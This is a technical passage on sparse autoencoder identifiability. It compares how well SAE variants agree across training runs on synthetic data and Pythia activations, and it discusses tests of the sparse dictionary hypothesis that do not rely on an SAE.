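Nelson and colleagues prove that SAEs from two training runs have nearly the same dictionary columns and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct almost every sample to within a small error, both dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP, and the supports and coefficients vary enough. The mismatch vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, they formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean, found that the assumption on the coefficients was too weak, and replaced it with a stricter one.

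On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction error is between 0.148 and 0.179 on inputs of length one, so we can conclude little about these SAEs from the theorem. The theorem also concerns only agreement between runs, and Nelson and colleagues say that their condition cannot show that an SAE has recovered the dictionary that generated the data.

The experiments compared four versions, each adding one change to the last, on synthetic samples and on Pythia activations. Both data sets have n = 768, and all the SAEs have 4,096 units. Code overlap is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the units. With k = 40, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active units are active in both runs.

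| Version | Code overlap, synthetic | Code overlap, Pythia | Column cosine, synthetic | Column cosine, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.606 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.873 |
| With approximate-RIP penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.933 | 0.858 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.999 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the final version agrees almost perfectly across runs and reconstructs with an error of 0.001. It does so at k = 40, above √768 ≈ 28, so recovery can succeed even when k exceeds the theorems' sparsity limits. On Pythia, most of the gain came from allowing signed codes. The penalty lowered the agreement of the codes, although it helped when orthogonal matching pursuit computed them instead of the SAE's encoder. Of the four versions, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but the least agreement.

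Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on real activations mainly to optimization, and perhaps to SAEs that are too small. Another possible explanation is that the activations do not follow the assumed model. The synthetic codes are independent, and each keeps only the 40 largest of 4,096 Gaussian values by absolute value, so every nonzero coefficient has a magnitude above about 2.6 and few exceed 4. Columns that are used equally often, independently and never with small coefficients may be much easier to learn than those of a language model.

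### Measuring sparsity with a tool that imposes it

A TopK SAE with k = 64 has at most 64 active units on any input, including noise, so its average firing frequency is at most k/m. Thresholds remove small coefficients, and training keeps the columns of standard SAEs from becoming too similar. Most of the measurements above therefore reflect both the activations and the SAE, and good reconstruction at small k is the main evidence that the activations themselves are sparse.

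The same problem affects attempts to count features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy of the units' shares of total activation, so 10,000 equally active units would give a count of 10,000. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated strongly with the true count (r = 0.94). For a language model, however, it counts the units that an SAE uses, and that count stabilizes as the SAE gets wider only with appropriate regularization.

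Readable descriptions of the units are not independent evidence either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically written descriptions of the units could still score highly at predicting when they fire. But few of these units reappeared across runs, while many did for the trained GPT-2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from random initialization scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

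Agreement across seeds is more informative because SAEs trained on the random network's activations do not agree. It shows that the trained network's activations contain directions that SAEs find repeatedly, but not that y = Ax generated those activations. Data that is not sparse could still have a best sparse approximation that SAEs find repeatedly.

### Tests that do not rely on an SAE

An independent test needs data for which the answer is known. One option is to add random directions to real activations, each with a chosen coefficient and a chosen low frequency, and count how many of them an algorithm recovers. This keeps the real noise, dense directions and correlations. Another option is to generate Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the activations. These samples have no sparse dictionary, so a statistic that takes the same value on them and on the activations is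 not evidence of one.

A provable algorithm could also test the activations directly, without an SAE. In the 2015 initialization method of Arora, Ge and colleagues, the weighted average computed from two samples has one dominant singular value if the samples share exactly one column. The fraction of pairs that pass this test should be about k²/m when k is small, which gives an estimate of sparsity. With m = 16,384, this is about 2% at k = 19. At k = 68, two samples share 0.28 columns on average, so about 21% of pairs should share exactly one.

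The computation is feasible. The method needs about mk samples, or 300,000 at k = 19, so testing 10,000 pairs at n = 2,304 takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, ignoring constants. This would take less than a minute on hardware that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Comparing all pairs of the 67 million samples given by the clustering formula would take about three hours, not counting the time to store and search the graph. One would first have to remove the mean and the dense directions, which would otherwise dominate the average. A failure would be hard to interpret because k is above the theorem's limit, but a clear pass would be evidence for the sparse model.

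Nobody seems to have published such a run. The closest is Chen and colleagues' GBA run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which their theorem does not cover.
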